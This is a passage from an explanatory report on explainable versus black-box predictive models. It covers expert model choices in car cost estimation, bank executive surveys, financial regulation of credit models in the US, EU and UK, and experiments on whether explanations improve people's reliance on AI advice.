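The error is the average size of a miss, scaled so that costs of different sizes are comparable. Gradient boosting's error was 20% lower than linear regression's. The experts knew that gradient boosting was the most accurate of the three models, but they chose one of the other two 74% of the time.

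When asked directly, they rated accuracy and explainability as about equally important on average, so this doesn't show that they cared far more about explainability. For each situation, they rated the relative importance of the two on a scale from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explainability matters most). The average was 5.68, with a standard error of about 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

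The models on offer help to explain the difference. Moving from linear regression to gradient boosting gained 1.27 points of perceived accuracy but lost 3.41 points of perceived explainability. Imagine an expert who gives explainability a weight of $w$ and accuracy a weight of $1-w$, and adds up the weighted ratings. This expert would choose gradient boosting only if

$$1.27(1-w)>3.41w$$

which means that $w$ must be below about 0.27. Linear regression wins for any weight between 0.27 and 0.69, and case-based reasoning wins above that. The calculation is rough, because a point on one scale may not be worth the same as a point on the other. But it shows how someone who cares equally about both could reasonably choose the less accurate model.

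The result might therefore have been different with other models to choose from. Hammann and Wouters did not offer a GAM, which would probably have been more accurate than linear regression and much easier to explain than gradient boosting. Their results show that the experts were reluctant to use this particular black box, but not how much accuracy they would give up if a better compromise were available.

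Some experts also had a minimum accuracy in mind, much like the preconditions in Evite and colleagues' interviews. One said case-based reasoning was off by roughly 20% on major assemblies such as the engine or chassis. The expert called this "by far too inaccurate" and felt obliged to use one of the other two models.

### When explanations matter more

Hammann and Wouters expected explainability to matter more when a task was uncertain, meaning that people had less information than they needed. An expert in that position has more reason to question a model, change its assumptions and compare its results with other estimates. To test this, the researchers varied five features of the situations, each with two possible values. That gives 32 combinations, and they used a balanced set of 16 to avoid tiring people. They then fitted this formula to the ratings:

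$$y_{it}=\beta_0+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\beta_k x_{kt}+\alpha_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is expert $i$'s rating in situation $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that expert's general leaning towards explainability or accuracy. Each feature $x_{kt}$ is coded as −1 or +1, so switching it from −1 to +1 changes the rating by $2\beta_k$. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain.

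| Change in the situation | Shift towards explainability, in points | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost is 20% over target instead of 5% | +0.93 | Strong |
| Development is at an early stage instead of a late one | +0.91 | Strong |
| Project is unpredictable instead of settled | +0.41 | Moderate |
| Estimate is for a whole car instead of an assembly | +0.29 | Weak |
| The car has a predecessor | −0.19 | None |

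Suppose the target cost of a car is €20,000. If the estimate is €21,000, a 5% error could mean that the car is actually on target, so the expert needs an accurate figure. If the estimate is €24,000, the same error would still leave the car well over target, and everybody wants to know what is making it so expensive. One expert saw no need to "calculate down on the last penny" early in development, when everything would look different in two months.

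The experts disagreed about when they needed explanations. Some wanted them for cars with a predecessor, because colleagues would ask why the new car cost €10 more than the old one. Others wanted them for completely new cars, where they had more assumptions to justify. One expert said an advantage of gradient boosting in unpredictable projects is that it can quickly produce new estimates for many designs.

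A simpler reading of the results is that people want an explanation when they expect to have to give one, so uncertainty may not be the best name for what these features have in common. An expert whose car is 20% over target doesn't necessarily have less information than one whose car is 5% over, but will face more questions. One expert described workshops in which colleagues challenge every part, and another spoke of having to "bring people on board" so that they accept the target. Hammann and Wouters suggest that accountability may explain why this effect was so strong. The interviews in finance also fit this reading, because staff wanted models they could defend to clients, committees and regulators.

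The effects were fairly small. None of the five features moved the average rating by as much as one point on the ten-point scale, and together they accounted for 12% of the variation. The researchers also used the experts' choices of models to estimate how much each expert valued explainability. By this measure, the effects of the cost target and the stage of development remained, but the effect of an unpredictable project was no longer significant. The experts' ratings therefore support the claim that uncertainty makes explainability more important more strongly than their choices do.

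All 40 experts worked for the same company, which paid for the study and had little experience with machine learning. Case-based reasoning resembled the way its staff already estimated costs when a car had a predecessor, so habit may explain some of the choices. The experts also didn't have to use the model they chose. Even so, their choices are better evidence about the trade-off than answers to a general question about preferences, because the experts knew the task well and had seen how much accuracy they would give up with each choice.

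### What executives say in surveys

Executives are more likely to approve a model than to use it, and two sponsored surveys give very different impressions of what they would accept. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. Microsoft and SAS, which sells analytics software, paid for the research.

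In 2025, the Harris Poll surveyed more than 800 data executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI models. Eighty percent said an accurate decision nobody could explain was riskier than a wrong decision that somebody could explain.

| | FT Longitude | Harris Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 300 bank executives | Over 800 data executives |
| Sponsor | SAS and Microsoft | Dataiku |
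| Options compared | A black box with better results, or an explainable alternative | An accurate but unexplainable decision, or a wrong but explainable one |
| Judgement | Whether they would accept the black box | Which option is riskier |
| Result | 63% would | 80% said the unexplainable decision |

The two results are compatible because one question is about willingness and the other is about risk, and banks routinely accept risk in return for profit. If the same people had answered both questions with these results, at least 43% of them (63 + 80 − 100) would have said both that unexplainable decisions were riskier and that they would accept a black box.

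The data executives seem to have been less relaxed about black boxes than the bankers, the opposite of what we would expect if builders wanted accuracy and business people wanted explanations. But the survey questions are too different to show that this common belief is backwards, and the surveys also differ in industry and year. Neither group consists of people who build models or use their outputs all day.

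The exact wording of the bankers' question also matters, and accounts of the survey differ on it. EconoTimes writes that the executives "would consider" less transparent AI. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports that they "would be willing to use" a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, writes that they "would choose" one. Considering a model is a weaker commitment than choosing it, since an executive can consider a model and then reject it.

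None of these versions gives the size of the improvement. An executive might accept a black box that doubled the profit on a loan portfolio but refuse one that raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81. The benchmarks suggest that gains over a good GAM are much more often like the second. The bankers may not have had credit models in mind, because 82% said their organisations already used generative AI in decision-making.

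The Dataiku question has a different problem, which is that it assumes the company knows the accurate decision is accurate. A lender doesn't know whether it was right to approve a loan until the borrower repays or defaults. Until then, an explanation is one of the few ways to check the decision, and staff can sometimes trace and correct an explainable mistake, so it is reasonable to call a single unexplained decision risky. But a lender that makes a million decisions a year can measure how often its model is wrong, and might sensibly prefer a well-tested black box to an interpretable model that makes many more mistakes.

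The sponsors have similar interests even though their headline figures seem to conflict. In October 2026, the month the survey results came out, SAS announced an AI governance product on Microsoft's online marketplace (SAS, 2026). If bankers are tempted by black-box models, they may need software to control those models. In Noto's article, a SAS executive compares the attraction of such models to a siren's song. Dataiku can use its own result similarly, because executives who fear unexplainable decisions are potential customers for AI oversight software. This doesn't make either percentage false, but both companies had a reason to ask questions that would produce a worrying answer.

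Together, the surveys suggest that many executives see black boxes as risky but would still consider using one for a large enough benefit. The surveys can't show how large that benefit would have to be, or whether executives value accuracy more than model builders do. Researchers could compare the two groups more fairly by showing them the same two models with the same figures and asking, for example, whether they would replace a readable model that stops 2,000 defaulters a year with a black box that stops 2,100.

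Even bankers who would accept a black box may not expect to use one freely. EconoTimes reports that 77% of those surveyed gave regulatory or compliance concerns as a reason for limiting the decisions AI makes alone, and 79% cited a lack of trust in the quality of their data. Only 10% said their bank already let AI make credit or risk decisions by itself at scale.

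## What do companies deploy, and how far does regulation decide it?

Gradient boosting, which produces black-box models, was the most common AI technique in UK financial firms in 2024. It accounted for 32% of the uses reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots, came second with 10%, ahead of random forests and decision trees. Regulation has not kept black boxes out of finance, but mainly affects how much explaining, checking and record-keeping a firm has to do when it uses one.

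The survey can't show how many important decisions depend on gradient boosting. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in importance and 16% as high, but the Bank did not report the mix of techniques at each level. A bank could use gradient boosting for marketing and a scorecard for mortgages. It might also omit the scorecard from its answers, because the Bank asked about AI, defined as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, and many bankers would not describe a table of points that way.

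The Bank found that 81% of firms that use AI applied some explanation method, and over half used three or more. The most popular were feature importance, which ranks the inputs across the whole model (72%), and Shapley values (64%). These are shares of firms, so a bank that explains one of its 40 models counts the same as a bank that explains all of them. A similar share of firms (88%) reported that they monitor accuracy or closely related measures.

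Despite explanation tools, only 34% of firms that used AI or planned to within three years reported a complete understanding of it, while 46% reported a partial one. The Bank attributed the gaps in understanding largely to models that firms had bought from other companies.

### Models from other companies

In the next edition of the survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of important in-house systems, but only 24% reported it for bought-in ones.

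Firms are also buying more of their important systems. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey, third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that in both years firms had deep knowledge of 77% of their important in-house systems and 24% of the bought-in ones. The share of important systems they knew deeply would then have fallen from about 58% to about 49% in two years, only because they bought more of them.

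A company that buys a model may have no say in the choice between accuracy and interpretability. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the buyer can use post-hoc methods only when the vendor lets it run the model on cases it chooses. In the 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI, and 40% named information security and operational resilience.

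Comparisons between the two editions are rough, as the regulators cautioned. The 2026 survey had 196 respondents, and only 105 completed the full version. The mix of AI had also changed. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of all reported systems in 2026. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. Banks may still have as many predictive models as before, since each new chatbot or coding assistant raises generative AI's share. They probably still rely mainly on predictive models to approve loans, because no more than 9% of respondents expected to let AI agents approve customer outcomes, or do similarly sensitive work, within a year.

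Written policies were more common than regular checks. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

Predictive models are widespread outside the UK too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, across 151 jurisdictions. Three-quarters of the financial firms had adopted classical machine learning, the category that includes most predictive models, and 71% had adopted generative AI. Some 57% were at least piloting AI to detect fraud, and 54% to model credit risk. Classical machine learning includes both small decision trees and gradient boosting, so these figures don't show which kind of model firms prefer.

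The Cambridge researchers also surveyed 130 central banks and other regulators. Of these, 56% named opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk, fewer than named data privacy (80%) or unreliable output (70%). Among regulators, 38% said the regulated firm should answer for an AI system, compared with 18% of the industry and 16% of AI vendors. A bank that buys an opaque model may therefore expect the vendor to share the blame for the model's mistakes even though the bank's regulator disagrees.

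All of these figures come from finance, which is more heavily regulated than most industries. A retailer has fewer people to satisfy before it uses a black-box model, so it may choose differently.

### Reasons for a refused loan in the US

American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit to a consumer, whatever kind of model they use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act imposes this duty, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

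Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are short standard phrases linked to a model's inputs. Take the applicant from the earlier Shapley example, who had a predicted default risk of 20% compared with an average of 5%. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, it could produce the reason codes as follows:

1. Divide the extra risk among the inputs. The missed payment accounts for 9.5 points and low income for 5.5.
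2. Drop any input that lowered the predicted risk, since it can't be a reason for refusal. This applicant has none.
3. Combine inputs that describe the same thing, such as several measures of late payment, and sort the results from largest to smallest.
4. Keep the main ones, usually no more than four.
5. Replace each with a phrase. Regulation B's sample form includes "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

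The second phrase is accurate only if the model compares income with the size of the loan. If it uses income alone, the lender must write its own phrase, because picking the nearest item on a checklist does not satisfy the rule. The applicant learns which facts counted most but gets no advice on how to win approval next time. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone.

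Even with a readable scorecard, the main reason can depend on the people with whom the lender compares the applicant. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 75:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
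|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 28 | 25 | 8 |
| Income | 25 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| **Total** | **55** | **109** | **78** | **54** | **23** |

This person's biggest problem is payment history when they are compared with all applicants, but the age of their oldest account when they are compared with people who just passed. Both statements are true of the scorecard. SHAP also requires choosing a comparison group, because its results depend on whose predictions are averaged. Some disagreements about reason codes would therefore remain even if every lender stopped using black-box models.

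A lender that uses a black box also has to worry that the explanation is unfaithful to the model, and Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circular.

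A lender can therefore use gradient boosting and derive the reasons for a refusal afterwards, as long as it has evidence that they match the model. It could repeat the SHAP calculation with different random seeds and look for refusals where the main reason changes. It could also improve the input that SHAP ranks first, rerun the application and see whether the predicted risk falls. Failing these tests would show that some notices are unreliable, though a lender that passes could still be sending inaccurate ones.

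### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them depends solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. For years, lawyers disagreed about how much a company had to reveal.

The EU Court of Justice settled part of that argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment that the customer might not be able to pay. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand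 it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier. A lender can produce these for a black box as well as for a scorecard, so the ruling does not require an interpretable model. Using an interpretable model does not guarantee compliance either, since most customers would probably find 40 GAM curves as baffling as a formula.

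A simple and friendly explanation would still be inadequate if it were unfaithful to the model, because the Court asked for the principles that the company actually applied. A credit agency could not, for example, tell someone that their income was decisive when the model relied on their address.

Dun & Bradstreet's case also concerned trade secrets. A company that wants to keep these from a customer must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The customer might never see the formula, but a vendor whose model is a black box only because it is kept secret can't rely on that secrecy alone to avoid an explanation.

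The right does not apply if a person makes a real decision with the model's help. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, UK firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous. If EU firms are similar, many uses may fall outside the rule. But a company can't always avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the model's output. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

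### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with help from AI. It classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. One article covers explanations for the company that uses the system, and another covers explanations for the person affected.

Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives a person the right to have the company explain the main elements of its decision and the role the system played in it. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights,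 unless other EU law already gives them that right.

Suppose a loan officer sees a high risk score, studies the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan. The GDPR right might not apply, because a person made the decision. Under Article 86, the bank would have to explain how the score influenced the officer and what else counted. A SHAP explanation could help explain the score's role, but no explanation of the model could show what else the officer considered, so the officer would need to record their reasoning.

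Article 13 uses the word "interpret" only about the system's output, so a supplier can comply without building a model whose inner structure people can read.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as credit scoring, the new date would be 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining them would also be postponed. Whether a lender has to comply before the end of 2027 therefore depends on whether the proposal becomes law.

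### Do European supervisors forbid black boxes?

Some bank staff believe that they do, including two of the project managers whom Evite and colleagues interviewed. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, contradicts this in its guide to internal models. Banks use these models, with permission, to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses.

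Supervisors have good reason to care about such models, because a bank that underestimates defaults may hold too little capital. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million and loses 40% of the money on each loan that defaults. If its model predicts that 1% of the loans will default in a year, the bank expects to lose €400,000. If 2% default, it will lose €800,000. This can happen even if the model ranks every borrower correctly and has an excellent AUC.

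In July 2025, the ECB added a section on machine learning to the guide. The ECB (2025) said in its announcement that it expected machine learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Banks had asked for clearer expectations, according to the ECB's FAQ (2025). The section is still in the current version of the guide, published in June 2026 (ECB, 2026).

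iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), a journal published by a risk consultancy, describes what the ECB expects of banks that use machine learning:

- The bank should give an economic reason for the model's structure and inputs, and weigh any added complexity against the improvement in performance.
- If the model is hard to follow, the bank should use explanation methods to measure how much each input contributes, both overall and in individual cases.
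- The bank should document why it chose those methods, what their limits are and which users they suit.
- Validators should check at least once a year that the methods are still appropriate.
- Staff who override the model should understand what drives its results and consult the explanation tools first.

The ECB has not banned black boxes, and banks would have little need for most of these expectations if it had. According to iason, the ECB defines machine-learning models as ones that often have limited explainability, and it describes how banks can use them.

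The expectation about complexity may be the hardest to meet. A bank would struggle to show that a complex model is worthwhile without building a simpler one for comparison. Rudin had proposed a similar comparison. If a bank's GAM had an AUC of 0.80 and its boosted model 0.81, the bank would have to persuade the supervisor that the extra 0.01 justifies the added complexity. iason mentions no fixed minimum gain, so whether a gain is large enough probably depends on the bank and the supervisor.

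Switching to machine learning also creates more work for a bank. The ECB generally expects banks to treat a switch from mainly traditional methods as a material change, which needs approval. Models that update themselves need further justification, and the bank must prevent them from making material changes automatically. It must also record details such as random seeds, so that another expert could rebuild the model. Some banks may decide that a small gain in accuracy isn't worth the extra work, and their staff could then easily come to believe that the supervisor had forbidden black-box models.

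Past disagreements between supervisors may have encouraged the same belief. WatersTechnology's *EBA to consult on banks’ machine learning use* describes an earlier period when supervisors gave conflicting guidance on machine learning in capital models. Some people in the industry complained that national regulators gave some banks an unfair advantage by applying the same rules differently.

The ECB's guide applies just to the models a bank uses to calculate capital, so a model that only flags suspicious payments or chooses which customers see an advertisement is outside its scope. The boundary is less clear in lending. According to iason, a bank that doesn't make full use of its machine-learning capital model in its own decisions should explain why. The bank may therefore use the same model to calculate capital and to approve loans, so the ECB's expectations can affect loan approvals too.

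### Model risk in the US and UK

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with a looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

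The agencies treat complexity as one source of risk and recommend stricter checks for important models, but they do not tell banks to choose interpretable ones. A validator can examine the theory behind a model's design. When that isn't practical, the agencies suggest alternatives such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". For example, a bank could compare a boosted model's predictions with those of a scorecard and investigate the applicants for whom the predictions differ most. A bank that urgently needs a model can start using it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

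In the guidance, the agencies also expect a bank to learn how a vendor's model was designed, how well it performs and whether it remains suitable, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The bank can test the model's performance on its own customers, but it can't judge the design unless the vendor reveals something about it.

The US guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, although KPMG notes that the agencies plan to request information about them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit scoring models. None of this changes Regulation B, so a bank that ignores the new guidance still has to give a refused applicant accurate reasons.

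In the UK, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority introduced its own principles on model risk in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks must sort their models by importance and complexity, and they can consider how interpretable a model is when judging its complexity. A black box may therefore face a tougher review than a scorecard, but a bank can still use it.

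The FCA, which oversees how firms treat their customers, has preferred examples to new rules. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good practice and areas for improvement. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the FCA intends the collection to help firms apply the existing rules to AI. Firms may still face penalties under those rules. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn that the FCA is preparing to act on failings it has found at more than 200 companies. This is the lawyers' prediction, and the FCA may act on problems unrelated to explanations.

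### How much choice companies have

None of these rules requires a company to use an interpretable model. They differ in how much a company has to explain, and to whom:

| Task | Main rule | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a consumer loan in the US | Regulation B | Specific and accurate reasons, which it may derive after training |
| Refuse credit automatically in the EU | GDPR | An intelligible account of how it used the person's data, possibly a counterfactual |
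| Refuse credit in the EU with help from AI | AI Act, once its duties apply | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Calculate capital at a large euro-area bank | ECB guide | Adequate explanations, and evidence that the complexity is worthwhile |
| Manage important models at a large US bank | 2026 guidance | No specific kind of explanation |
| Forecast how much stock a shop will sell | None of these | Nothing |

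A company can satisfy any of these rules with post-hoc explanations if they are accurate and suit the people who receive them. An interpretable model can still be the cheapest way to comply, because it gives the lender exact contributions for its reason codes and avoids the yearly review of explanation tools. The cost of extra validators is hardest on small lenders, so under the same rules a small lender may choose a scorecard and a large one gradient boosting.

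A company's own policies can also be stricter than the law. A bank might ban black boxes from lending because it doubts its staff could defend them to a supervisor, or because it once had trouble getting a model approved. To outsiders, the ban would look like a regulatory requirement, even though another bank under the same supervisor might use a black box.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms found data protection and privacy rules the most restrictive, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and then by the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to try to achieve good outcomes for retail customers. Data protection law includes the right to an explanation, but it also limits how firms collect and share personal data. Those limits apply to scorecards too, so the ranking can't show how many firms gave up a black-box model because they would have had to explain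 it.

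## Do explanations lead people to trust the right models?

Explanations do little to help people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. People say they trust a model slightly more when it comes with explanations. In some experiments they also follow its advice more often, but they tend to do so even when the advice is bad.

### Trust, following and appropriate reliance

A survey can ask people whether they trust a model, and an experiment can count how often they follow it. Neither number shows whether they follow it in the right cases. Take an invented loan officer who reviews 100 applications with help from a model that is right about 80 of them. The officer either approves or refuses each one, so overruling wrong advice always produces the right decision. Here is how the officer might do without explanations and with three different kinds:

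| | Right advice followed, out of 80 | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
| Explanation A | 75 | 16 | 91 | 79 |
| Explanation B | 79 | 11 | 90 | 88 |
| Explanation C | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |

With explanation A, the officer follows the model 11 more times and makes five more mistakes. In a survey, this would probably count as a success, because the officer seems to trust the model more, but the lender would now do better to let the model decide alone. Explanations B and C both raise the number of right decisions to 88. With B, the officer accepts more of both the right and the wrong advice, which helps because most of the advice is right. Only C makes the officer better at judging the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the accuracy of the final decisions can't show which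 of these two things happened.

Researchers can test whether people follow advice only when it is right by asking them for an answer before and after they see the advice. They then calculate how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer resist wrong advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with measures like these. People who trusted the system more were better at accepting right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. People who correctly understood which inputs mattered made better decisions overall, although they also accepted too much wrong advice.

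Explanations are only weakly linked to stated trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. In a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that trust was more closely associated with how accurate people thought a system was than with how well they felt they understood it.

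### Seeing the model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a readable model better than a black box. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, so its weights showed exactly how it worked.

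The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

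People who could see the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-input black box rated theirs. But they followed their model no more closely, even though people would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had just copied the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. The weights showed the cause of the error, but people who could see them corrected it less than people with a black box did. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, had similar results, except that the difference in stated confidence disappeared.

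For the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the prediction, then

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the simple visible model and the eight-input black box. But people who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than similar people had in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment.

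The final experiment tested whether people had missed the mistakes because the weights took up too much of their attention. Some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among them, those who also saw the weights did almost as well as those who didn't.

A company could copy both remedies by asking staff for their own judgement first and by flagging unusual cases. Both would also work with a black box. The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did, and an experienced valuer would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. Even so, the results count against the idea that people will catch a model's errors simply because they can read the model.

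### Stock allocation at a fashion company

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (2022), DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied employees doing their normal jobs at Tapestry, which owns the Coach and Kate Spade brands. These employees, called allocators, decided how many of each product to send to each store.

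Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes two systems that advised the allocators. For half of the decisions, they received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which anyone could follow, and for the other half from a black-box machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The two systems performed about equally well, but when demand seemed highly uncertain, the allocators accepted more of the black box's recommendations and achieved better results with it. Overruling the simple average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

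The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They call the first reason "overconfident troubleshooting". When the simple system made a surprising recommendation, allocators made up a story about what had gone wrong and adjusted the recommendation. For instance, if an allocator knew that a low recommendation was based on three weeks of sales, they might blame bad weather and send more handbags. The story could be true, but allocators overestimated how well they understood the causes of demand. When they used the machine-learning model, they had nothing to base such a story on.

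The second reason is "social proofing". The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the black box, and took their involvement as a sign that it worked.

This second reason makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the systems differed in their data and in who had helped build them, as well as in whether people could read them. If the allocators' colleagues had tested the simple average instead, staff might have accepted more of its advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions the same and found no difference in how closely people followed the simple visible model and the complex black box. The Tapestry study is still valuable because the decisions affected real sales.

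People who could see the apartment model corrected a bad prediction too little, while the allocators in the other study made the opposite mistake and corrected good recommendations too much. One plausible reason is that the allocators had years of experience on which to base an objection, whereas the apartment participants were looking at many unfamiliar numbers. If so, a company can't assume that a readable model will always make its staff more trusting or always more sceptical.

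### Explaining right and wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with them. In these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would improve their results. The AI would have done better still without them:

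| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predict a person's income group (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Estimate apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and paid them more for correct answers. After screening, each condition had about 100 people.

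When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When they also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the most influential words, they got 88% right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was the same in the other two tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people may have learned to be more careful.

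LIME's faults can't explain the whole result, since explanations written by a person brought no significant improvement either. The researchers also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

People's ratings of the AI's help were a poor guide to whether it improved their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-written explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group's decisions were not significantly better. A company that asked its staff which display they liked would probably choose the explanations.

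### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer research suggests that explanations may help a little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people had to choose between two answers. The results use Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

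| Comparison | Difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in the most reliable studies only | 0.05 |
| The same, in the least reliable studies only | 0.28 |

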